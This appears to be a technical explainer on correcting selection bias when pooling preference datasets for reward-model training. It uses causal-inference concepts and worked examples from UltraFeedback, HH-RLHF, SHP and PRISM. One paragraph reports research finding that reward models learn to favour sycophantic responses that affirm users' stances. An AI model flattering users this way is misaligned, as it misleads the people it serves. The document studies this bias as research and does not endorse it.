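# Correcting selection bias in preference datasets pooled from many sources

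## Preference data, reward models and the terms of causal inference

A preference dataset records judgements about which of two texts is better. AI developers use such data to teach language models what people want. They first fit a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Developers often merge datasets that other groups collected for their own purposes, with different people judging and different models writing the responses. The resulting pool is not a random sample. Some prompts, responses and judges were far more likely to end up in it than others, which statisticians call selection. Correcting selection bias therefore starts with asking whose preferences, over which texts, the learned reward represents.

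Medical researchers have faced a similar question for decades, since they often have to judge treatments from hospital records rather than experiments. They use methods from observational causal inference, and most of these methods also apply to preference data once the terms are translated.

### One comparison

Each record in a preference dataset, called a comparison, contains a prompt, two responses, and a verdict on which is better. The example below comes from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), about 385,000 comparisons that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues assembled from Reddit. The full record is in a copy of the dataset's documentation on the data-hosting site DagsHub.

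| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A post in a cooking forum: "What's the best way to disassemble raspberries?" The poster wants the individual seeds, has about 10 pounds of fruit and finds tweezers slow. |
| Response A | "Pectinex, perhaps?" The commenter describes an enzyme that loosens the tissue in citrus fruit and might free the seeds. |
| Response B | A remark that raspberry stains fade within weeks, with the hope that the owner of a stained dress gets plenty of photographs. |
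| Scores | 340 for A, 166 for B |
| Timing | A appeared two seconds after B |
| Verdict | A preferred |

The rater is the person or model that gives the verdict, and here it is a crowd of Reddit users voting comments up or down. SHP's builders inferred a preference where the later comment had the higher score, because an earlier comment has more time to collect votes and its lead might reflect only that exposure. Response B reached a score of 166 without answering the question. Voters may have found it charming, but the record has no field for who voted or what they were looking for. Most preference data includes even less. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analyst typically gets the prompt, the two responses and the label.

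SHP includes only Reddit forums with at least 100,000 subscribers, posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2. To find posts, its builders started with the highest-scoring ones in each forum and searched for others like them. They also caution that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. A reward model trained on SHP therefore learns what these users upvoted on popular posts.

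HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, went through different filters. Language models wrote its responses, and individuals judged them during live conversations. Ethayarajh's group nonetheless trained two preference models on SHP and the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, which together form a small pooled dataset with two sources (a source is one of the original collections). The larger model reached 72.8% accuracy on test data. This accuracy measures how well the model predicts verdicts that came through the same filters, not how well it would predict anyone else's.

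### From verdicts to rewards

A verdict names a winner, while a reward is a number. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The model assumes that a rater prefers $y$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

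The log-odds of preferring $y$ equal the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

To fit the model, developers replace $r$ with a neural network $r_\theta$ and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. That means minimising the loss

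$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^w,\,y^l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^w) - r_\theta(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the response that won, $y^l$ is the one that lost, and the sum runs over all comparisons. If the network scores the enzyme comment 2 points above the stain comment, the raspberry record adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores them the other way round, the record adds 2.13, and training shifts the scores accordingly.

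Both formulas contain only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the reward of every response to the raspberry question therefore changes neither the differences nor the predicted probabilities. More generally, shifting the reward by any function of the prompt alone leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). We can learn from comparisons how much better one raspberry answer is than another, but not whether a good raspberry answer deserves a higher score than a good answer about tenancy law. Raw scores from different prompts have no common zero point, so it is a mistake to read them as if they did.

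This gap in knowledge is harmless in the next stage. The language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt gives the algorithm no reason to favour one over another. The greater danger is that training pushes the language model towards texts unlike any that raters compared. The reward model will still score those texts, using whatever it learned from the texts in its training data.

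Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fitted reward represents. Their analysis centers on the conditional preference distribution, which gives, for each prompt and pair of responses, the probability that one response beats the other in the data. The comparison distribution gives how often each pair appears in the data, whichever response won. They prove that, apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average, over the comparison distribution, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rate at which $y$ beats $y'$ in the data and the rate that the rewards imply. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

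If some reward function reproduces every preference rate in the data, and the network is flexible enough to express it, then training with enough data recovers those rates for all the pairs that occur, common or rare. But real preferences may not fit any single reward function. For instance, they can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Training then settles on a compromise, which the most frequent pairs influence most. Pairs that never appear have no influence, so their predicted rates are extrapolations. Even a perfect fit recovers only the rates among the raters who judged each pair, and those raters may not be representative.

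### Kidney stones

Medicine has long faced that last problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a 1986 comparison of open surgery and a keyhole procedure for removing kidney stones.

| Success rate | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
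| Keyhole procedure | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The keyhole procedure does better overall but worse in both groups of patients, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Doctors could see how large the stones were and tended to give the keyhole procedure to patients with small ones. Small stones are easier to treat by either method, which explains the procedure's better overall results.

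A doctor choosing a policy wants to know how many patients would recover if all of them had open surgery, and how many if all of them had the keyhole procedure. The overall column does not contain these numbers. In causal inference, the operation is the treatment and success or failure is the outcome. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one for each operation, but only one of them happens. The other has to be estimated from similar patients who had the other operation.

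Here the patients being compared should have stones of similar size. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. For each operation, *Causal Confirmation Measures* weights the success rate in each stone-size group by that group's share of all patients, instead of its share of the patients who had that operation. With those weights, open surgery would succeed about 83% of the time and the keyhole procedure about 78%, nearly the reverse of the original result.

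Four more terms describe what went into this calculation:

- A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Stone size influenced both the doctor's choice and the chance of success.
- The propensity is the probability of receiving a treatment given what the records show about the patient. For open surgery it was 24% with small stones and 77% with large ones.
- An outcome model predicts the outcome from the treatment and the recorded facts. In this case it is just the four success rates by operation and stone size.
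- The target population is the group that the answer is for. The advantage of open surgery is about 5 percentage points among all 700 patients, but 6 among those with small stones and 4 among those with large ones.

It is easy to forget to choose a target population, but *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, states that a measure of effect is undefined until one is chosen. For example, a clinic that sees only large stones should not quote the 5-point figure, because that figure describes a different population.

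None of this protects against an unrecorded confounder. In *Confounding*, Bottou gives the example of an experienced surgeon whose availability could have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome. Accounting for that availability might reverse the conclusion again. Random assignment removes this problem because a coin toss is unrelated to stone size, surgical skill or anything else about the case.

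### The same terms for preference data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the terms of causal inference to reward models. The treatment is the full text the rater sees (the prompt and both responses), and the outcome is the rater's preference.

| Term | Kidney stones | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Open surgery or keyhole procedure | A prompt with its two responses |
| Outcome | Success or failure | The verdict |
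| Potential outcome | The result a patient would have had under either operation | The verdict a rater would have given on any pair, including pairs never shown to that rater |
| Confounder | Stone size | A cause of both what a rater compares and which response the rater prefers, such as the rater's goal |
| Propensity | Chance of open surgery, given stone size | Chance that a comparison is collected or labelled, given what the data records about it |
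| Outcome model | Success rate by operation and stone size | A model that predicts the verdict from the prompt, the responses and any recorded context |
| Target population | All 700 patients | The prompts, responses and raters whose preferences the reward should represent |

In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, expertise has the same role as stone size. Medical experts and ordinary users both type questions into a chatbot and judge the answers. The experts ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and like them. If the data does not record who is an expert, people in general appear to prefer jargon in answers to specialised medical questions. The reward model may then favour jargon even when a frightened patient asks about a rare disease. If researchers had assigned the prompts at random, ordinary users would have judged answers to the niche questions as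 well. The two groups would still disagree, but each would make up the same share of the judges for every kind of question.

The analogy is looser in one respect, because the kidney study had only two treatments and hundreds of patients for each. Prompts and responses can be combined in practically endless ways, and often only one person judges a given pair. There are too few judgements to estimate a success rate for each exact text, so an outcome model has to generalise from texts with similar features. An ordinary reward model is already an outcome model of this kind, with the Bradley–Terry form built in and usually no information about the rater. Whether its predictions can be interpreted causally depends on assumptions about the data, chiefly that every confounder was recorded and that every relevant combination of text and rater had some chance of appearing.

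In *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, Mathur and Shpitser (2024) distinguish selection bias relative to the general population from bias relative to the selected sample itself. A model could predict the preferences of Reddit voters exactly and still be wrong about those of the wider public. If voters with different tastes also gather on different threads, the model could be wrong about Reddit voters too, because it would be predicting how the regulars of one forum would vote in another. The problem is harder still when a verdict's presence in the data depends on the verdict itself, which statisticians call missing not at random.

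### Noise and shortcuts

Raters hesitate, misread and click the wrong button. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the usual practice as treating their disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. If the disagreement is random, collecting more data removes most of the resulting error. When 70% of a population prefers one response, an estimate from 100 random verdicts will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 by about half a point. Stray clicks leave a small bias however large the dataset. If one verdict in ten flips at random, an 80% preference shows up as 74%, which shrinks the learned reward gap but preserves the order of the two responses.

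Selection bias can reverse which of two answers appears to be preferred. Suppose experts prefer a jargon-heavy answer 90% of the time and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time, and experts make up a tenth of the target population but half of the raters. The true preference for the jargon-heavy answer is 36%, but the data will converge on 60%. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

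Surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 show that a larger sample can give a less accurate estimate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two of them with the country's official vaccination records. The larger survey, which did not use probability sampling, had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. A designed survey with a median of 2,700 respondents had an average error of 14%. The larger survey's figures already included a weighting correction, so weighting can still leave large errors.

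Selection bias is also easy to confuse with a learned shortcut, a superficial feature such as length that the reward model uses in place of quality. Selection can produce such a shortcut. If the long responses in a pool mostly came from a stronger language model, length and quality are correlated, and the comparisons give the reward model little basis for telling them apart. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several shortcuts to the training data of widely used reward models, where preferred and rejected responses differ in the relevant feature. To correct this, it adds pairs in which the rejected response has been altered to show more of that feature. This can work even when no one knows how the imbalance arose.

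But a reward model can also favour a feature because raters do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and finds that if raters tend to prefer responses that affirm the user's stance, the reward model favours them too. Correcting for selection would not remove this preference. A developer who reweights a pool to match the target population can remove a preference for length that came from an unrepresentative mix of sources, but if the target population itself prefers long answers, the corrected reward model will still favour them.

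## How models, prompts and raters enter a pooled dataset

The RLHFlow mixture is a public pool of preference data that developers have used to train many open reward models. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built it from existing collections because most open projects cannot afford new human judgements. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trained on a version with 796,391 comparisons from eight sources. The original list has the same eight sources with the same counts, plus a coding set and a mathematics set that together add about 53,000 comparisons.

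| Source | Comparisons | Prompts | Origin of the prompts | Origin of the responses | Origin of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 63,591 | Six existing datasets | 17 language models | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 76,086 | Existing maths, coding and logic problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo by default, stronger models where it failed | A check against reference solutions |
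| HH-RLHF, helpful half | 115,396 | 115,092 | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers |
| SHP | 93,301 | 31,003 | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit votes |
| Four smaller sources | 85,742 | 37,098 | Various | Language models | People or GPT-4 |

Among the smaller sources, people judged HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, while OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two sets of dialogues, Distilabel-Capybara and Distilabel-Orca. Across the pool, 45% of the verdicts came from GPT-4, 34% from people, and 20% from checking answers against reference solutions.

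These proportions depend heavily on how each source turns responses into comparisons. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and Dong and colleagues kept all six possible pairs except ties. HH-RLHF has one pair for nearly every prompt. As a result, UltraFeedback supplies 20% of the prompts but 43% of the comparisons, while HH-RLHF supplies 36% of the prompts but 14% of the comparisons. The usual Bradley–Terry loss counts every comparison equally, so a pairing rule, rather than a decision about the target population, gives GPT-4's judgements in UltraFeedback about three times the total weight of the crowdworkers' judgements in HH-RLHF.

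### Which responses meet

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each prompt. They included larger and smaller models from the same family so that one family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it sometimes graded its own answers.

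UltraInteract pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. To find the correct one, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, first sampled 20 attempts and picked a correct one at random. If there was none, they tried progressively stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. If that also failed, they gave the model the reference answer and had it write a solution from that. On hard problems, the winning response is therefore more likely to come from a strong model or one that had seen the answer, while the losing response need not come from either. A model trained on these pairs could learn to prefer the stronger model's style instead of correct reasoning.

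SHP's responses come from people, but Dong and colleagues also filtered its comparisons. They kept only those in which the winning comment scored more than twice as high as the losing one, and at most five per post, which left 93,301 of about 385,000. The raspberry comparison, at 340 to 166, barely meets the score requirement.

The sources also differ in how the lengths of winning and losing responses compare. In the filtered SHP data, winning comments average 174 tokens (words or pieces of words) and losing ones 89. In UltraInteract, the winners are slightly shorter than the losers (397 tokens against 417), and in Distilabel-Orca they are much shorter (165 against 261). Whether a pool appears to favour long answers therefore depends partly on how much of each source it contains.

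*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) gives direct evidence that reward models pick up on which language model wrote a response. Its reward models were trained on PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models. Of the features tested, the identity of the responding models best predicted how well the reward models did on each comparison. The reward models favoured certain language models, broadly the same ones that the human raters favoured, and did much worse on unseen comparisons in which a favoured model had lost. The input did not include model names, so the reward models must have relied on traces in the text.

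### What the prompts are for

The two halves of HH-RLHF come from different crowdworker tasks, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful output, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve and red-team conversations tended to get worse. Anyone merging the halves has to reverse the red-team choices first, or the reward model will learn to reward harm.

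The halves also differ in which models answered. Anthropic collected the data in three phases, with better models in the later ones:

| Responding models | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial model, with a preference model picking the best of several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

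About 95% of the red-team comparisons use unselected responses from the initial model, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. If harmful requests seem to get clumsier answers in this dataset, the reason may therefore be how the responses were produced rather than the requests themselves. The RLHFlow pool avoids this problem by taking only the helpfulness comparisons, but it then has to get most of its deliberate safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, which makes up 3% of the pool's comparisons.

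Other sources use prompts selected for what they reveal about a model. Cui and colleagues included every prompt from the TruthfulQA dataset and from FalseQA's training set, to cover truthfulness. Yuan and colleagues kept problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. Both are sensible ways to get informative data, but neither gives a representative sample of what people ask a chatbot.

### Who judges

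A large dataset may come from only a few people. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They reviewed these workers' conversations and kept a list of those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, expecting good writers to also be good judges. They later vetted workers from Upwork, another platform, in a similar way. The researchers did not select workers for agreeing with them, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. The helpful half of HH-RLHF therefore reflects the preferences of a small group of workers whom Anthropic chose for their writing.

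Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited raters much more carefully. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to language models and rate the replies. The British and American samples aimed to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and elsewhere quotas gave each world region a similar share. The whole sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

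PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts. They chose between an open conversation, one about their values and one about something controversial, and then picked a topic. Some topics were more common among particular groups, although each topic drew prompts from a diverse set of people. Because the people who raised a topic also judged the answers, PRISM has few ratings from people who would never have raised it. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the highest-rated one supplied both responses in every later turn, so raters didn't see how the other models would have handled a follow-up.

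Community Alignment makes it partly possible to separate raters' preferences from their choice of prompts. Its raters also judge answers to their own prompts, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. An analyst can use those prompts to compare different raters' preferences on the same question. All four responses at each turn come from one model and are sampled to differ more than ordinary repeated samples would. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

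Community Alignment includes a second wave of participants, recruited to bring in people with less formal education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did notably worse on unseen comparisons from people with less formal education, and found no difference in English proficiency or topics discussed that would explain the gap. Nearly everyone in this group came from the second wave, so it is hard to separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment wave.

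Public comparison sites rely on volunteers. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. Visitors decide whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote, while the site decides which models answer. Voters are probably more interested in new language models than the general public is, and the site doesn't recruit them to fill quotas. Arena's raters therefore select themselves and choose their own prompts, much as PRISM's do, but no survey describes who they are.

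Using GPT-4 instead of human raters removes the recruitment problem, but the labels then reflect one model's preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on GPT-4's scores, and it correctly predicted 68.4% of the verdicts in SHP and 66.7% of those in the helpful half of HH-RLHF. When they added training data from those two sources and from a set of summaries, accuracy rose to 73.7% and 71.0%. On WebGPT, a human-judged dataset that neither version had trained on, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. The extra data seems to have taught the model what those particular raters liked and little that transferred to new ones, though WebGPT's verdicts may be too noisy for any model to do much better.

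### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. For pooled preference data, the graph needs six nodes: the source, the rater's goal, the prompt, the responses, the verdict, and inclusion (whether the comparison ends up in the pool). Each arrow has a documented example.

| Arrow | Example |
|---|---|
| Source → rater's goal | Anthropic ran a helpfulness task and a red-team task |
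| Source → prompt | SHP takes popular posts from 18 Reddit forums |
| Source → responses | UltraFeedback draws on its own pool of 17 models |
| Rater's goal → prompt | A red-teamer asks about robbing a bank |
| Rater's goal → verdict | The red-teamer picks the more harmful response |
| Prompt → responses | A harder problem in UltraInteract brings in a stronger model |
| Prompt and responses → verdict | The effect that a reward model should learn |
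| Prompt → inclusion | UltraInteract keeps problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed |
| Responses → inclusion | UltraInteract drops code that fails a syntax check |
| Verdict → inclusion | Anthropic drops comparisons with the weakest preferences |

The rater's goal is a confounder because it influences both the prompt and the verdict. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) drew smaller graphs of this kind for two of the sources in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. In the HH-RLHF graph, the confounder is the task, which influences the prompt and the verdict. In the SHP graph, it is the forum, which also influences the responses because its members write them. Anthropic's three phases suggest that the HH-RLHF graph needs another link, since red-team prompts were mostly sent to the initial model and helpful prompts were often sent to a later one.

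Factors that affect whether a comparison is included distort the data in a different way, because an analyst sees only the included comparisons. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Fifty strongly prefer the first, ten strongly prefer the second, and the other forty have weak preferences that split evenly. The first answer wins 70% of all comparisons, but 83% once the weak preferences are dropped. Dong and colleagues apply a similar filter across their pool, removing comparisons with small score margins wherever scores exist. Their cleaning steps together removed roughly 10% of the data.

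Researchers can also use a reward model to choose what enters the next pool. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the responses in five open datasets with a reward model from Dong and colleagues, and used those scores, among other signals, to choose comparisons for a new mixture. For four of the five datasets, the reward model's scores matched only 70–80% of the recorded verdicts. Some of the mismatches are surely labelling errors, but others may be real preferences missing from the reward model's training data, and filtering on its scores makes those preferences even rarer.

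### What merging throws away

The original releases vary widely in how much of this graph they record. Verhoeven and colleagues count 77 fields about each rater in PRISM, which also records details of the conversation and the responses, and 28 in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF has no demographic information, according to *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), though its two halves reveal the rater's task. SHP names the forum, which roughly indicates what the voters wanted. Djuhera and colleagues found that open preference datasets mostly lacked detailed annotations of individual comparisons.

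Merging usually keeps only the prompt, the responses and which response was preferred. The source, the rater's goal, which model wrote each response and the strength of the preference are lost unless someone keeps a column for them. Ye and colleagues ignored HelpSteer's separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, reasoning that developers often lack such information.

The source is the easiest of these to keep, since whoever merges the files knows where each record came from. An analyst who knows the source can also recover much of the rest from the original papers, which describe the models, tasks and filters. But later papers can misreport these details. Dong and colleagues' table lists GPT-4 as the annotator for UltraInteract, whereas Yuan and colleagues judged solutions against reference answers and used GPT-4 to write critiques. An analyst who relied on the table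 would mistake labels based on reference answers for GPT-4's judgments.

Selection is harder to reconstruct because a pool contains no rows for ties, for weak preferences or for problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved. The published filtering rules show what kinds of comparison are missing, but rarely how many there were or how they would have been judged.

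## When selection changes the learned reward

Suppose 95% of a pool's comparisons concern cooking and 5% concern law. A reward model trained on the pool will know less about legal answers, but what it learns about them need not be wrong. Uneven sampling does no lasting harm under three conditions:

- Some reward function reproduces the true preference rate for every pair of responses, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.
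- The network is flexible enough to express that function.
- Selection depends only on the texts, so the recorded verdicts on a pair are typical of what the target population would say about it.

The predicted rates then converge on the true ones for every pair that the data cover, however rare the pair.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The inputs differ between training and use, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no method can then beat ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor. Its examples include logistic regression, which is equivalent to Bradley–Terry training when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

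Imbalance still costs precision. With $n$ comparisons, the error on the target population is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information of the source and the target, a measure of how tightly one typical comparison from each pins down the model's parameters. Suppose the reward model has one parameter for cooking and one for law, and the target population asks about each equally often. The trace is then 0.5/0.95 + 0.5/0.05, or about 10.5. A balanced pool would have a trace of 2, so the skewed pool needs about five times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. That is expensive, but more data solves the problem.

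### How often each pair appears

To see what happens when the conditions fail, group the training records by pair. Say that $y$ beat $y'$ in a fraction $p$ of their comparisons, and that the reward model predicts a fraction $q$. The average loss for this pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$. This splits into a term that depends only on $p$, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is zero when they match. Adding up all the pairs gives the decomposition of the loss by Pukdee and colleagues:

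$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\omega$ is the win rate in the data, $\tilde P$ is how often each pair appears, and $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the reward.

Selection on the texts changes only $\tilde P$, the weights in this average. The weights make no difference if one reward function can bring every divergence to zero, but otherwise they affect how the fit trades off one divergence against another. Selection on raters or on the verdict itself, by contrast, changes $\omega$, the rate the model is fitted to match.

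More data does not remove the error caused by a poor fit. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model and on preferences altered so that they did not fit, while keeping the best-fitting reward the same. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted preference rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fit the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining difference in error came from preferences that no reward could reproduce.

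### Three responses, four datasets

Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. No set of three rewards can match all these rates. An 80% preference needs a reward gap of 1.39, so A would have to be 2.77 above C, which implies that A beats C 94% of the time. The reward model has to compromise, and the compromise depends on which pairs are in the data:

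| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: B beats C | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Equal thirds | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 27% | 80% | 60% |
| *True rates* | *80%* | *80%* | *60%* |

The reward model trained on the last dataset ranks B first, although A beats B four times out of five. The raters compared A and B only with C, and B did better against C than A did. The model can make this error even if the data include some A–B comparisons. If the other two pairs are equally common, it ranks B above A whenever A–B comparisons make up less than a seventh of the data.

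The figures for equal thirds follow from a result that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved about the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward. When both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. B wins 20% of the time against A and 80% against C, which balances only if the A–B and B–C gaps are equal. Call that gap $d$. For A, the actual win rates are 0.8 and 0.6, so

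$$\sigma(d)+\sigma(2d)=0.8+0.6=1.4,$$

which gives $d\approx 0.576$. The two predicted rates are $\sigma(0.576)=0.64$ and $\sigma(1.152)=0.76$. The model gets A's average right while getting both of its individual match-ups wrong.

Munos and colleagues use this property to prove that the reward depends on the sampling distribution whenever the model is wrong. If the best fit misstates how often $y$ beats $y'$, sampling $y'$ more often and halving the share of every other response gives the misstated pair more weight in $y$'s average. The old rewards then no longer balance, so at least some of them have to change. This happens even with unlimited data and the same set of responses. The theorem assumes independent draws, which many sources do not use. UltraInteract, for example, pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. The decomposition of the loss, however, holds no matter how the pairs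 were formed.

### Near-duplicates and rare alternatives

The makeup of a pool can shift these averages even if nobody chooses which pairs to compare. Suppose a source contains four nearly identical versions of C, perhaps because one language model tends to give the same answer, and raters compare every pair equally often. A now wins an average of 64% of its comparisons and B wins 68%, because B has four chances to beat a version of C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

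In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested this effect with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. When they gave less weight to responses that resembled many others, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the scores. They built the example to show the problem, so it is weak evidence of how often duplicates matter in real datasets.

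A small change in sampling can change which of two nearly tied responses the learned reward ranks first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater. Each type follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but their combined preferences do not. Raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, even with infinite data. Those two are nearly tied, since raters across both types prefer the second to the first only 50.2% of the time. The researchers also estimated rewards for three political groups from a survey question about electric cars that 5,101 people had answered. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative changed the top-ranked answer.

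*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) considers users who disagree, and compares the average satisfaction that the best possible language model would give them with what standard training achieves. It finds that the ratio between the two has no upper limit if the responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. This is a worst case over all possible populations and starting models, not an estimate for any actual pool. It does suggest that sampling the two responses independently gives users some protection.

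### When the network is too limited

The second condition can fail even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO fits the reward that the language model's own probabilities imply for each response to the raters' verdicts. Its loss is also a sum of divergences, each weighted by the number of times that pair was compared.

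In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the language model has only one adjustable parameter. Near its starting point, it can express only rewards of the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, training sets $\alpha$ close to 1 to match them. The second response, which is the best, then gets a reward of about −1 and ranks last. Raters prefer it to the first response 73% of the time, but the model predicts 12%.

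Real reward models have billions of parameters rather than one, and Ge and colleagues argue that models this large come close to satisfying their assumptions. This is a good reason to worry less about the second condition, the network's flexibility. But a larger network does not help with the first condition or fix the A, B and C example, because the Bradley–Terry model still gives each response a single score and compares two responses by subtracting one score from the other.

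### Margin and connectivity

Even when all three conditions hold, a finite dataset may leave some rankings uncertain. Pukdee and colleagues show that two quantities matter. The margin is the gap between the true rewards of two responses. A wide margin is forgiving, since an estimation error has to exceed it to reverse the order. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the data constrain the comparisons that matter in use. Formally, it is

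$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions that the network could express, $\Delta$ is the reward gap for a pair, and $Q$ is the distribution of pairs in use. Imagine searching for two reward functions that agree on the training pairs but disagree on the pairs in use. If such functions exist, connectivity is low, and the data cannot tell us which of them is right. The bound on the squared error in the reward gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

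In a pool with two sources, raters in the first might compare answers A and B, both written by strong language models, while raters in the second compare answers C and D, both written by weak ones. If no one compares answers across the sources, we could add 10 points to the rewards of both C and D and fit the data equally well. We therefore can't learn from this pool whether the strong models' answers are better, and collecting more comparisons of the same two pairs wouldn't help.

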